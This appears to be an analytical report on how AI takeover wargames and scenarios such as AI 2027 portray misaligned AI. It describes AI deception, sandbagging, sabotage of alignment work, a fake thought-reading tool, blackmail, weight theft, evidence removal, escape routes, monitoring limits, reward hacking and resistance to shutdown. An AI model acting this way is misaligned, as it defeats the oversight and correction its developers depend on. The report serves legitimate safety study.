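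The introductory scenario of The Treacherous Turn sets the AI's goal in advance instead of leaving it to dice or the players. According to the call for test players, *AI takeover tabletop RPG The Treacherous Turn*, the AI was built to play games, and its developers have put it in a nursing home. It has noticed what looks like a huge game world outside but can't get to it. The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* (2023) page says that expressions of human happiness count as points in this new game, and the AI has to get as many as it can. A smile counts whether or not the person is happy, so players can do dreadful things to the residents without anybody having to imagine a villain.

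The AI starts in a stage called "Confinement". It specialises in physical, agentic and epistemic theory, which are the game's names for areas of skill, but it has no digital theory, even though many of the obstacles are digital. This is a sensible design choice because the players have to plan ways around the AI's gaps, perhaps by getting a human to help. They would have nothing to plan if the AI could do everything.

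Kokotajlo recommended the game as a way to "red team" AI safety, which means looking for holes in a plan by taking the attacker's side. A group that believes in a particular route to AGI, safety strategy and set of regulations can write all three into a scenario and then try to beat them. The game is less useful for studying trust between people and AI, because the game master plays all the humans and hears the group discuss every scheme. The game master also decides how gullible each human is, such as the security guard in the nursing home.

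The Endgame, a larger game by D. Scott Phoenix, uses both arrangements at once. About 40 people play for three rounds in teams, and one team of three is called "The AI". *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026), a game designer's notes on a trial run in Berkeley, reports that the players weren't sure what this team was. Some thought it was an autonomous superintelligence, others that it was people misusing powerful AI models. The confusion matters a lot in a negotiation, because a criminal who uses an AI can be arrested or bought off, and neither would obviously work on the AI itself.

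### Language models as players

A reader of Mowshowitz's account asked why AIs hadn't played the AIs. Language models now take part in wargames, but they usually play roles other than an AI. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI system that played a hostile state against human players in a NATO crisis in the Arctic.

The same is true of a simulation from May 2026 in which four language models compete to build AGI. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each company has computing power, capital and influence, plus scores for traits such as risk tolerance and openness. Each turn represents a year, in which a company may take up to two of seven actions, including buying computing power, lobbying its government and undermining a competitor. The models can send each other short messages. Before a player's moves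 take effect, a jury of three language models reads the player's reasoning, checks the moves against the rules and the company's profile, and can send a proposal back up to twice. Other juries score how well the companies and the world are doing.

In dozens of three-year runs, a breakthrough in alignment research tended to make the companies more open, while a partial government takeover of computing power led them to hoard resources. Runs in which the models exchanged messages scored higher for general prosperity. DeepSeek's model kept becoming more transparent and democratic than its profile called for, and the developers suspect that their set-up may encourage good behaviour. The models also responded to the scoring, buying computing power when resources counted for more, and acting more honestly and holding back from the race when alignment counted for more. The developers acknowledge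 that three turns are too few to show whether any cooperation would last.

None of this shows how a misaligned AI would act. The models represent companies, and each profile estimates a company's values without giving the AI a secret aim of its own. In the current version, the players always tell the truth about their actions and a jury reads their reasoning before anything happens, which would make it very hard for an AI to deceive its developer. The game's developers say they would like to try it with deception and hidden information, which would bring it closer to the problem of misaligned AI.

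A language model could play the misaligned AI in a game with human players. It might be a more demanding opponent than a person because it would never tire, could read every public document in the game and could run as several copies at once. But it would still be acting a part, and its portrayal would draw largely on what people have written about dangerous AI. A model that actually had hidden goals would have a reason to play badly, to reassure the humans.

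### Playing something smarter than any person

Adler admits that the plans he made as the AI were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence would have come up with. Mowshowitz thought the AIs were the hardest roles to play. A person can pretend to be greedier or braver than they are, but can't come up with moves that are beyond their own ability.

The objection is weakest early in the game. In April 2027, the AI is a superhuman programmer, but its judgment of people and politics may be no better than the player's. A person could also do much of what a misaligned AI might do at this stage, such as lying about a test result, exploiting a quarrel or asking for more access than it needs. The objection gets stronger with every round, and by the last one the player may be impersonating an AI that can outthink everyone at the table.

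The objection applies more to the AI's defeats than to its victories. If a human wins as the AI and the facilitator's rulings were fair, a smarter player in the same position should be able to do at least as well. Successful takeovers in these games therefore deserve some attention, but failed ones are poor evidence of safety because a superintelligence might still have won. The value of a successful takeover as evidence also depends on how well the AI's human opponents played. A tired official, for example, may concede things that a real government wouldn't.

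Time limits make the problem worse. If a 30-minute round represents three months, the player gets ten minutes to act for each month, the same pace as in the Munich version. The AI being played would have the whole month and thousands of copies working on the problem. One suggestion in response to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* is to let an online crowd play the AI, so that it can think about more things at once than the humans in the room. The Treacherous Turn does this on a small scale by having its players share one AI. Adding players helps with speed and breadth, but their ideas are still human ones.

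The usual remedy is to let the player name a result without explaining how to achieve it. The AI's player says "I break into the company's backup servers", and the facilitator decides whether a system of that ability could do it. This is reasonable, since a person playing a general doesn't have to command actual tanks either. But it leaves the facilitator to work out what a superhuman system could do, perhaps in only a minute. Someone who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures game wished that either could respond accurately to inventive strategies, instead of depending on a game master's hurried decisions.

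Dice make the uncertainty visible and stop a facilitator from just favouring one side, but someone still has to set the odds. Suppose the AI tries to copy itself to a hidden computer once in each of four rounds. If the facilitator rules that a five or six on one die is a success, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (2/3)⁴). If only a six counts, the chance is 52 per cent (1 − (5/6)⁴). Both rulings seem plausible, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

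Contrary Research uses no dice in its game inspired by *AI 2027*. Five teams submit their decisions in private, and an AI game master determines what happens. The organisers say that results depend on strategy and negotiation, not luck. No human has to improvise rulings, but the model's assumptions about what a powerful AI can do replace the facilitator's, and they are harder to question.

Organisers can also state the AI's abilities in advance. The AI Futures exercise does this by following the *AI 2027* timetable, so the player knows roughly what the character can do in a given month and doesn't have to argue for it. The notes on The Endgame propose a similar system for a revised version, in which the AI's players would begin as spectators and gain abilities as companies release better models, until at "Tier 6" or so they were practically unstoppable. Only they would know what tier they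 had reached. This secrecy is a good idea, since real developers may not know how capable their AI is, and it would force the other players to test the AI before relying on it.

Even when the AI's ability level is specified, players can interpret it differently. "Superhuman at persuasion" could mean a very good salesman or someone who can talk any president into anything. The order in which the AI gains abilities also matters, and Mowshowitz found that the game depended a great deal on when superhuman persuasion appeared. If the AI gains it before it can run factories and power plants, it will need people and be able to win them over, but if it gains it later, it may not bother persuading them.

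At the extreme, the players' assumptions about the AI's ability can replace its moves altogether. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* recounts a game in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. The AI openly went rogue, and governments around the world unplugged the servers. But locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers. In a discussion at the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost. They thought the AI would find some way to expand its power, by hacking, by manipulating people or by a method none of them could imagine. They may well have been right, but a group that assumes the AI has unimaginable methods will reach the same verdict after almost any shutdown that misses a copy, however well the humans have played.

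## How written scenarios give the AI goals and a plan

In a game, the organisers usually give the person playing the AI a goal, and that person thinks up the moves. Scenario writers have to supply both the goal and the moves, and explain where the goal came from if they want readers to believe the story. *AI 2027* was meant as a forecast, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, so its misaligned AI rests on assumptions about training, what an AI would gain by escaping and how well people can watch it, some of which a reader can accept while rejecting others.

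### How training gives Agent-4 its goals

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to build advanced AI, ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its models, Agent-0 through Agent-5, mainly to speed up its own research, so each one helps build the next.

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that an AI has reflexes rather than goals early in training, when it is learning to predict text, and develops goals later, when the company trains it to carry out tasks. An agent succeeds more often when it clearly understands its task, so training strengthens a drive to understand tasks. The model picks up other drives in the same way, including self-presentation, a tendency to show its results in the best light. The writers admit that this is speculation, since nobody can inspect a large neural network and list its drives.

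OpenBrain also trains each model to memorise the Spec and reason about its rules. The company can check how a model behaves, but not why. A model that passes the company's tests may have adopted the Spec, but it may instead be obeying for now because obedience serves some other goal, or following the Spec only in situations that resemble its training.

Honesty is the clearest example of this difficulty. Agent-3 flatters its users, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. During that training, the researchers catch it lying less often, but they would see the same decline if it were getting better at lying. They can tell honest answers from dishonest ones on well-defined machine learning questions and reward the model accordingly, but on most other subjects they can only reward answers that look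 honest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model scores zero for admitting that it failed, one point for an undetected lie and minus one for a detected one. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of lies about machine learning, a lie there scores −0.8 points on average (0.1 − 0.9), and the model learns to tell the truth. If they catch only 20 per cent of lies about another subject, such as the company's long-term strategy, a lie scores 0.6 points on average (0.8 − 0.2), and the same training teaches the model to lie about that subject.

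Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human speed. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part concerned honesty. It comes to like success and progress in AI research, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must and hopes somebody will abolish them.

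The comparison to a chief executive assumes that the AI has ambitions that last for years. It is easy to believe that flawed training would make an AI dishonest, but lasting ambitions are a much bigger assumption, because an AI could learn to cheat on each task and still not care what happens after the task ends. AI 2027 argues that Agent-4, whose copies it treats as one collective, wants to survive and expand for the same reasons companies and bureaucracies do. More resources help with almost any goal, and organisations that don't look after themselves tend to lose out to those that do. This is plausible for a group of AIs that runs large projects for months.

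### Why Agent-4 stays in the data centre

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The tests measure only its ability to do this, not whether it would want to. Agent-4, which is far more capable, makes no attempt to leave.

Agent-4 stays because it has more to gain than by escaping. As long as it seems aligned, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including designing Agent-5. The company wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 plans to make it serve Agent-4. An escaped AI would have to find computers to run on and hide from everyone looking for it. Inside OpenBrain, Agent-4 has some of the largest data centres in the world and permission to do almost exactly the research it needs. Learning how to give a successor Agent-4's goals is very similar to learning how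 to give it the Spec's, so Agent-4 can do most of the work openly.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say in a footnote that they could be wrong about escape, for three reasons. Agent-4 might find it too hard to control its successor's goals. Getting caught might also do Agent-4 little harm, because a company in a race could retrain its remaining copies too hastily for the training to work. And copies outside the data centre could act quickly and aggressively without waiting for human approval.

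The case for staying also depends on how likely Agent-4 thinks OpenBrain is to catch it. The plan works only if Agent-4 keeps the company's trust until Agent-5 is ready. An AI that expected to lose that trust in a few weeks would have good reason to prepare an escape.

### How OpenBrain catches it

OpenBrain catches Agent-4 that same September. Agent-3, which helps supervise it, finds that adding random "noise" to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a model that improves was probably using part of its ability to do the task badly, and the noise disrupted that effort. Other tests, loosely comparable to brain scans, show the copies thinking a great deal about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has to think about these subjects for safety research, but it also seems to think about them during other work.

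Each of these results could have an innocent explanation, so the researchers can make only a circumstantial case. They also depend on Agent-4, the system they suspect, to run the company's cybersecurity. Agent-3 copies read every line of code, but Agent-4 is much smarter and knows how to look good to them. Reading its thoughts as well would take a lot of computing power. If OpenBrain uses 1 per cent of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitor needs a tenth as much as Agent-4 to run, it can check only about a tenth of what Agent-4 computes.

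AI 2027 says in another footnote that Agent-4 could very plausibly have avoided being caught. Agent-4 is somewhat superhuman at the research it is sabotaging, and nobody knows how hard a leading company would look for sabotage. It might also need to lie and deliberately underperform far less than it does in the story. If OpenBrain had noticed nothing, its researchers would have had no reason to write their memo or ask for a pause, and the story would presumably have gone straight to its worse ending.

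### The vote

The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 help design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to *The New York Times*. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee that includes both government officials and OpenBrain's leaders.

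The researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise of more safety training, better monitoring and almost no delay. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would reverse the decision.

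The AI is the same in both endings, with the same goals and the same evidence against it, and it never lobbies the committee. The fork is meant to show what a human decision can change, so the AI has to stay passive while the humans decide.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes small changes to the Spec and does some retraining, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 is as misaligned as before, but it has become more careful. It behaves as a player here because it adapts its conduct to the humans' actions.

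### Agent-5's single goal

Like OpenBrain before it, Agent-4 now has to work out how to make a more capable AI share its goals. It has far more labour for this than OpenBrain, which has about ten alignment researchers with access to its secret work. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies of itself, now running at 60 times human speed. But its own goals are a jumble of drives, and it can't tell which it would keep if it thought them through.

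Agent-4 puts off deciding what it ultimately wants and builds Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is to gather power and resources and remove threats, so that Agent-4 can grow and flourish in whatever way it eventually decides on.

The writers' guess about the AI's goals was probably wrong, as Lifland admitted. Much of the race ending would stay the same anyway, because an AI that wanted something quite different could still use a successor that collects power on its behalf. The ending would change if Agent-4 wanted something that people could easily give it, or cared about people for their own sake.

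Agent-5 deceives its makers more skilfully than Agent-4 did. When the humans ask Agent-4 about its research, it claims the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every test case, then wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

### Why it waits

By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but humans might still be able to shut it down. It prefers to gain power gradually as a trusted adviser to officials, and it commits crimes such as blackmail only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out.

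Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain in a note why Agent-5 is patient. It wants the resources of space as well as those of Earth, and it would lose only a tiny part of the total by starting to collect them a few years later. It could lose everything in a failed coup, because humans still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical power.

Let *p* be the chance that Agent-5's coup succeeds now, *q* the chance that it succeeds later, and *d* the share of the gains it would lose by waiting. Waiting is better when *q*(1 − *d*) is greater than *p*. If the chance is 90 per cent now and 99 per cent later, Agent-5 should wait unless it would lose more than about 9 per cent of the gains. If it would lose only a millionth, an improvement in the odds of about one in a million is enough to justify waiting.

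An AI that mainly wanted to finish this month's work would reason differently, because a delay of several years would defeat nearly all of its purpose. An AI would also act sooner if waiting reduced its chances. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 competing-AIs scenario, the misaligned AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10 per cent. They expect that chance to shrink because the United States has much more computing power, so they settle for a deal. Agent-5, by contrast, can be patient because OpenBrain is ahead of everyone else and the Chinese AI eventually agrees to cooperate with it.

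The joint successor to Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart attacks only in mid-2030, two and a half years after a coup first became plausible. It kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. By then, people have come to think of alignment as a solved problem. Their trust has grown with every quiet week, although a misaligned AI waiting to attack would have behaved in much the same way as an aligned one.

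This is one of the scenario's strongest points, but it also makes its claims about the AI hard to test, since even years of good behaviour can't disprove them. Only evidence from the AI's internal workings, or from situations in which it believes nobody is watching, could do that.

### How the slowdown ending stops Agent-4

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running for now but locks the shared memory that its half a million copies have used to exchange thoughts. The copies now have to write to each other in English on Slack. Agent-4 mostly sticks to its assigned work because it knows the humans are watching. But it has already told many lies, and its copies have to invent new ones to support them.

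Weaker models read all the messages and help the researchers find these lies, which become training data for a lie detector. OpenBrain had lie detectors before but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment experts, five times as much expertise as it had, partly to reduce groupthink.

The researchers then take versions of Agent-4 saved one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate each one and ask them all the same questions about their research. All the versions give the simplest excuse, that humans couldn't understand the work. The questioners are experts in that subject, so they ask for details, and the versions contradict each other.

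The method works because the versions share an aim but can't agree on a story. If each question has four equally believable false answers and two versions choose between them at random, the chance that they give the same answers to five questions is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. Real copies might match more often, since they are nearly identical and may well invent the same lie. The scenario allows for this by having the versions give the same simple excuse, but it assumes that their answers differ on the details.

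The answers reveal that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's thoughts. It kept this secret because people could have used the solution to align Agent-4 or its successor with the Spec. OpenBrain's leaders finally have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors remark that most people would have needed far less.

OpenBrain restarts Agent-3 and builds a new model, Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 can speed up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, with goals of its own, because its training rewards much the same behaviour as before. But it can't plot for long without the researchers reading about it, so it can't act on a plan that depends on secrecy.

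The researchers use this transparency to refine their training method. They train a model, compare its thoughts with the Spec, change the method and train another. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. According to a footnote, OpenBrain has Agent-4 help train Safer-1 because unassisted humans can no longer keep up with the research. This is a strange risk to take, since Agent-4 was sabotaging this kind of work a few weeks earlier, and the story doesn't cover what it might have done with the opportunity.

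### Would Agent-4 give in so easily?

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes the race ending as the only realistic one. MIRI says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles", but accepts that it was never meant to be very realistic.

One reader raised a more specific objection, asking why Agent-4 let OpenBrain lock the shared memory. The reader argued that Agent-4 should have realised the company had caught it, because it knows the techniques that could expose it and can read the company's network traffic through its role running cybersecurity.

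Kokotajlo had already considered this problem and left the story as it was. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research and much weaker at office politics. If it were good at politics, it would probably get its way with the committee, as it does in the race ending. The committee might also have decided out of Agent-4's sight and acted before Agent-4 could react. An earlier escape would have been very risky.

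The reader answered that doing nothing was risky too if the committee had a real chance of voting to slow down. Locking the memory would also take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the AI in charge of security. Agent-4 had at least three quieter options:

- It could plant a hidden way out of the network that would still work after a shutdown.
- It could let a competitor steal its weights and blame the difficulty of defending against hackers.
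- It could help the committee members who wanted to continue, or leak embarrassing facts about the ones who didn't.

Kokotajlo called the objection the best he had received and found these strategies plausible, though he thought the first two were probably riskier than the third. He also said that none of this had happened in the project's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. This suggests a weakness in using wargames to check a scenario. If the players never think of a move, the writers may leave it out too, even though a superhuman AI would be more likely to think of it than either group.

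In his comments on the 2026 competing-AIs scenario, Kokotajlo said the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 accepts its shutdown without a struggle. He now thinks Agent-4 would probably find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping.

The 2026 scenario shows what such resistance might look like. Agent-4 plans for the possibility that OpenBrain will catch it. It treats smuggling out its own weights as a last resort, because it would then have little computing power, no excuse if anyone noticed and no powerful ally. It decides to let the next Chinese theft attempt succeed and hides the traces, which is very close to the reader's second suggestion. When the government has a rival company's AI examine it, Agent-4 removes the most damaging evidence from its records and casts suspicion on the other AI. The president still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, but by then the order can't reach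 every copy.

This is a more convincing opponent than the Agent-4 of the slowdown ending. Its goals are almost the same, but it predicts what the humans will do next and prepares for it, as a competent person playing the role would.

### Scenarios in which the AI has no plan

Writers can also tell a story about dangerous AI without giving the AI a plan. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios, written for the Centre for Future Generations to help policymakers test their ideas against different futures. According to the Centre's online version of the study, *The future of AI*, the scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

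In the scenario "The Plateau", companies run out of good training data. They train AI agents by trial and error, using software to mark the results, and the agents often learn to trick the software instead of mastering the task. This is misalignment as this report uses the term, because the developers wanted the agents to do the work. But the agents don't hide a long-term aim or try to influence their successors, and their cheating mainly makes them less useful.

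The two endings depend on whether one very large training run succeeds. In the first, the new agent is only slightly better, investors lose interest and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the second, the run succeeds, and the company OmniAI soon offers a similar model whose weights anyone can download. OmniAI adds safeguards against retraining the model for harmful purposes. A research collective breaks them in December 2027, and criminals use the unrestricted versions to attack shops, transport networks and local governments.

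Once an AI's weights are on the internet, nobody can recall them. In the 2026 competing-AIs scenario, Agent-4 publishes its own weights for this reason. In "The Plateau", a company publishes an AI's weights for the public good and other people misuse them. In both scenarios, governments face a capable AI that they can't delete, but in "The Plateau" their opponents are human criminals, whom they can arrest or deter.

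"Big AI", another of the five, assumes much more capable agents that carry out long, complicated tasks. People still set the objectives and have to check the work. In one of its endings, "Silicon Blackmail", a handful of companies that control AI, rather than the AI itself, have the power to blackmail governments.

| Scenario | The AI's goals | Its plan | Its response to human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
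| *AI 2027*, race ending | Success at tasks, AI progress and more power for itself | Build a successor that serves it, then wait | Becomes more careful after the vote and hides the evidence |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same | The same, until OpenBrain uncovers it | Invents new lies, but doesn't resist the shutdown |
| 2026 competing-AIs scenario | Long-term goals that conflict with its makers' | Shape its successor, with escape routes prepared | Expects a shutdown and works around it |
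| "The Plateau" | High marks from the software that checks its work | None | Learns to trick new marking software |
| "Big AI" | Objectives that people set | None of its own | Carries out instructions, with some mistakes |

These two scenarios raise questions about open models, cybercrime and the power of large companies, and Özcan and colleagues didn't need an AI with a plan to raise them. But whether the AI has a plan affects what a safety measure can achieve. When an agent in "The Plateau" cheats, its developers can improve the marking software, and they have to do so again if it finds another trick. OpenBrain's quick fixes after the vote leave the company worse off, because Agent-4 learns from them what the humans are looking for.

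## Whether copies count as one actor or many

In AI 2027, Agent-4's plan works only if 300,000 copies keep the same secret. Any copy could tell OpenBrain what the others are doing, but none does. The company instead gets its evidence from tests and from contradictions between saved versions. A reader can accept the scenario's account of Agent-4's goals and still doubt that so many copies would act as one.

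### Three ways of counting

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 copies of one model, with 700 answering customers' complaints and 300 checking the answers and reporting mistakes to the bank. Counting copies gives 1,000 AI actors, while counting models, meaning sets of weights, gives one. Counting AI factions gives two if the checkers really try to catch mistakes, but one if every copy's main goal is to make the model look good.

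The right response to a lie depends on which count is correct:

| What the bank counts | AI actors | What to do after catching one copy in a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000 | Stop that copy and start another |
| Models | 1 | Distrust all 1,000, including the checkers |
| AI factions | 1 or 2 | Find out which other copies share the liar's goal |

A faction can also include more than one model. Once Agent-5 is running, OpenBrain uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor it. Agents 2 and 3 are too far behind to understand what they see, and Agent-4, the most capable of the three, is colluding with Agent-5, its successor.

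Even the number of copies is inexact. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Several copies, some of which may be smaller, specialised models, hand each other parts of a task to do one programmer's job, so an outsider who talked to "one" of these programmers would be dealing with a small team.

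### The argument for a single Agent-4

In AI 2027, by September 2027 OpenBrain's staff routinely say "Agent-4 thinks that" about the whole collective instead of any particular copy. AI 2027 adopts the same usage from then on and defends it in a footnote, on the grounds that Agent-4's copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation, so the collective has far less trouble with internal factions. The collective tries to survive and gain influence, but a single copy doesn't care if it gets shut down, because copies start and stop all the time in ordinary research and one that resisted would get in the way.

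The story's training methods are another reason to expect the copies to act as one. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on research problems that it has to solve with a thousand other copies, and the score depends on how impressive the result is. A copy that hoarded its findings or protected itself at the group's expense would tend to lower that score, so this training should produce copies that work well together.

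It is less clear that good team members would also be good conspirators. The bank's checkers are team members too, and they do their job well by exposing other copies. If OpenBrain trained some copies by rewarding them for finding sabotage, those copies would be less likely to side with the collective.

The footnote also contains the awkward qualification that medium-sized subdivisions of the collective try to preserve themselves too. For example, 20,000 copies might spend a month learning to read an AI's thoughts while another 20,000 design a faster way to train models. If there were only enough computing power to continue one project, each group would have a reason to exaggerate its results, as competing departments do in a company. The groups might still agree about OpenBrain. But the losing group could gain something by telling the humans what the winners were hiding, and the story never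 shows how Agent-4 would prevent that.

Agent-5's copies are more closely connected. In November 2027, its 400,000 copies share a memory bank and work together as a "near-perfect hive mind". Some copies handle classified information on separate, highly secure computers, after special training to keep secrets. The humans' attempt to make these copies loyal to somebody else fails because Agent-5 has built in loopholes that let them pass on anything that would help the rest.

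Time also makes it harder to treat the copies as one actor. If Agent-5 thinks 200 times as fast as a person, six months are equivalent to a century of human thought (200 × 0.5 = 100 years). *AI 2027* notes that institutions could rise and fall inside the collective in that time, and that new ideologies could spread, yet Agent-5 still has the same aim at the end. Few human movements keep the same aim for a hundred years. Unlike them, an AI could keep its original weights and compare its later self with them, but only if it understood its own mind, as Agent-5 does.

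### Copies as a population

The idea that one model's copies could form something like a nation predates this scenario. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, set it out in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI no smarter than people could still defeat them because there would be so much of it.

His calculation compares the cost of training an AI with the cost of running it. He used estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing figures that suit an early arrival, around 2036. Training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ elementary calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that did the training could therefore run the AI for

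10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

If the copies ran side by side, there would be about 300 million of them for one year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, so they might soon number in the billions.

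Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies would fall to 30 million if each copy needed ten times as much computing power. AI 2027 describes only 300,000 copies of Agent-4, but they think at 50 times human speed. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million copies at human speed, a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure.

One critic doubted that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within a year, or that these workers would be useful outside certain kinds of office work. The critic also thought a takeover would require far fewer.

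Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for later posts. Whether the copies would work together can't be inferred from his numbers, and he doesn't claim that it can. In a footnote, he suggests that the AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts, which would give them a way to conspire but wouldn't explain why they would want to.

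This premise matters most in Cold Takes' reply to an objection about the balance of power. The objection is that if many companies and governments have advanced AI, no single one can bring down civilisation. Cold Takes replies that what counts is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This is correct if AIs with different owners side with each other. If they side with their owners, then 300 million copies divided among five governments are five rival forces, and the balance of power still works.

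### One informer in 300,000

A larger population also has more members who might reveal the plan. Suppose that each copy of Agent-4 has a one in 10,000 chance of telling OpenBrain, and that the copies decide independently. Ten copies would almost certainly keep the secret. Among 300,000 copies, about 30 would tell on average, and the chance that none would is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in ten trillion.

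No human conspiracy of that size could survive such odds. The argument for treating the copies as a collective must be that they don't decide independently. They have the same weights, so if one would keep quiet in a given situation, the others would too. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, 300,000 copies would be as likely to keep a secret as one.

How close a real model would come to that extreme depends on how much its copies' situations differ. Copies read different files, follow different instructions and talk to different people. A copy that spent a week helping a worried safety researcher may respond to a question about sabotage differently from one that spent the week writing code.

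Uniformity also helps the humans. If all the copies are nearly alike, a company can learn about 300,000 of them by studying one. It can put that copy in thousands of slightly different situations and look for one in which it admits the plan. Copies that differed more would be harder to study this way, though they would be easier to divide.

### Goals from the system prompt

In the 2026 version of the AI Futures exercise that used OpenAI's model specification, the person playing the AI often had AIs with different system prompts conflict with each other. The same person played both sides, so neither could surprise the other, but the game did at least allow instances of the same model to oppose each other.

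A reader of one player's account thought the game still had too few system prompts. The reader argued that many of the goals in today's AI systems come from the system prompt and the software around the model, while the specification mostly sets limits. If that remains true, there will be thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals, and a game with one to four system prompts would leave out nearly all of that variety.

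A participant in the game agreed that it contained thousands or millions of factions but said they were very unequal. OpenAI's data centres ran a huge number of copies with essentially the same system prompt, designed to work together towards OpenAI's goals. These copies made up 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and slightly more than 50 per cent at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. A game could therefore reasonably represent one to four AI factions, plus many minor AIs that might cause trouble or give warnings but had little power.

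The players also tried to include the public's AIs. For part of the game, the public couldn't use the best model, and one AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another phase, anyone could use the most advanced models. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, though they might have during a pause, presumably because the leading AI would have stopped extending its lead.

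The reply is persuasive about power, but it isn't independent evidence about how concentrated AI will be, because the players' starting assumptions included who owned the data centres. The shares of computing power resemble those in AI 2027, where OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's total in August 2027 and would have 50 per cent if the government gave it the data centres of its American competitors.

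The two commenters also left open where a misaligned AI's goals would come from. If they come mainly from its system prompt, the largest faction's goals are roughly the ones OpenAI gave it, and the main danger is what OpenAI might ask for. Agent-4's goals, however, come from training and are therefore in its weights. Running its copies with a million different system prompts would give them different jobs but wouldn't make them separate actors, because they would still share an interest in what happens to Agent-4.

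A developer could test whether copies of a model share an interest by assigning them opposing roles. One copy might argue for retraining the model and another against it, with a reward for the winner. If the copy arguing for retraining keeps losing debates it should win, the weights it shares with its opponent may be influencing its behavior more than its prompt is. It could also lose because the case for retraining is weak, so the developer would need to run the same debate about another company's model for comparison.

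### The effective number of actors

A formula can turn the argument about unequal factions into a number. Let *s* be a faction's share of whatever gives it power, such as computing power. The effective number of actors is

*N* = 1/Σ*s*²

*N* is 1 divided by the sum of the factions' squared shares. With four equal factions, each share is 0.25 and each square is 0.0625, so the squares add up to 0.25 and *N* is 4. If one of the four has nearly everything, *N* is close to 1. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, so that a dozen parties with one seat each add little to the count when two large parties hold almost all the seats.

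The participant in the 2026 game gave only rough totals, so the individual shares below are illustrative. In both cases, five factions together hold 90 per cent, and the rest is split among factions too small to affect the result.

| | One dominant faction | Five similar factions |
|---|---|---|
| Shares (per cent) | 50, 15, 12, 8, 5 | 20, 18, 18, 17, 17 |
| Sum of squares | 0.296 | 0.163 |
| Effective number of actors | About 3.4 | About 6 |

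The exact division among the smaller factions makes little difference to *N*. If the largest faction has 50 per cent and the top five have 90, *N* is between about 2.4 and 3.4. If the largest has 20 per cent and the top five still have 90, *N* is between about 5.9 and 6.2. "One to four" therefore fits the game when OpenAI's army was at its height, but it is too low for the start of the game if the top five factions already had their 90 per cent by then.

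The formula does not account for alliances. If the four smaller factions in the first column unite against the largest, the shares become 50 and 40 per cent, and *N* falls from 3.4 to 2.4. The formula also leaves out differences in ability. If the dominant faction has a better model that gets three times as much done with the same computing power, its share of the useful work is 75 per cent, and *N* falls to about 1.7.

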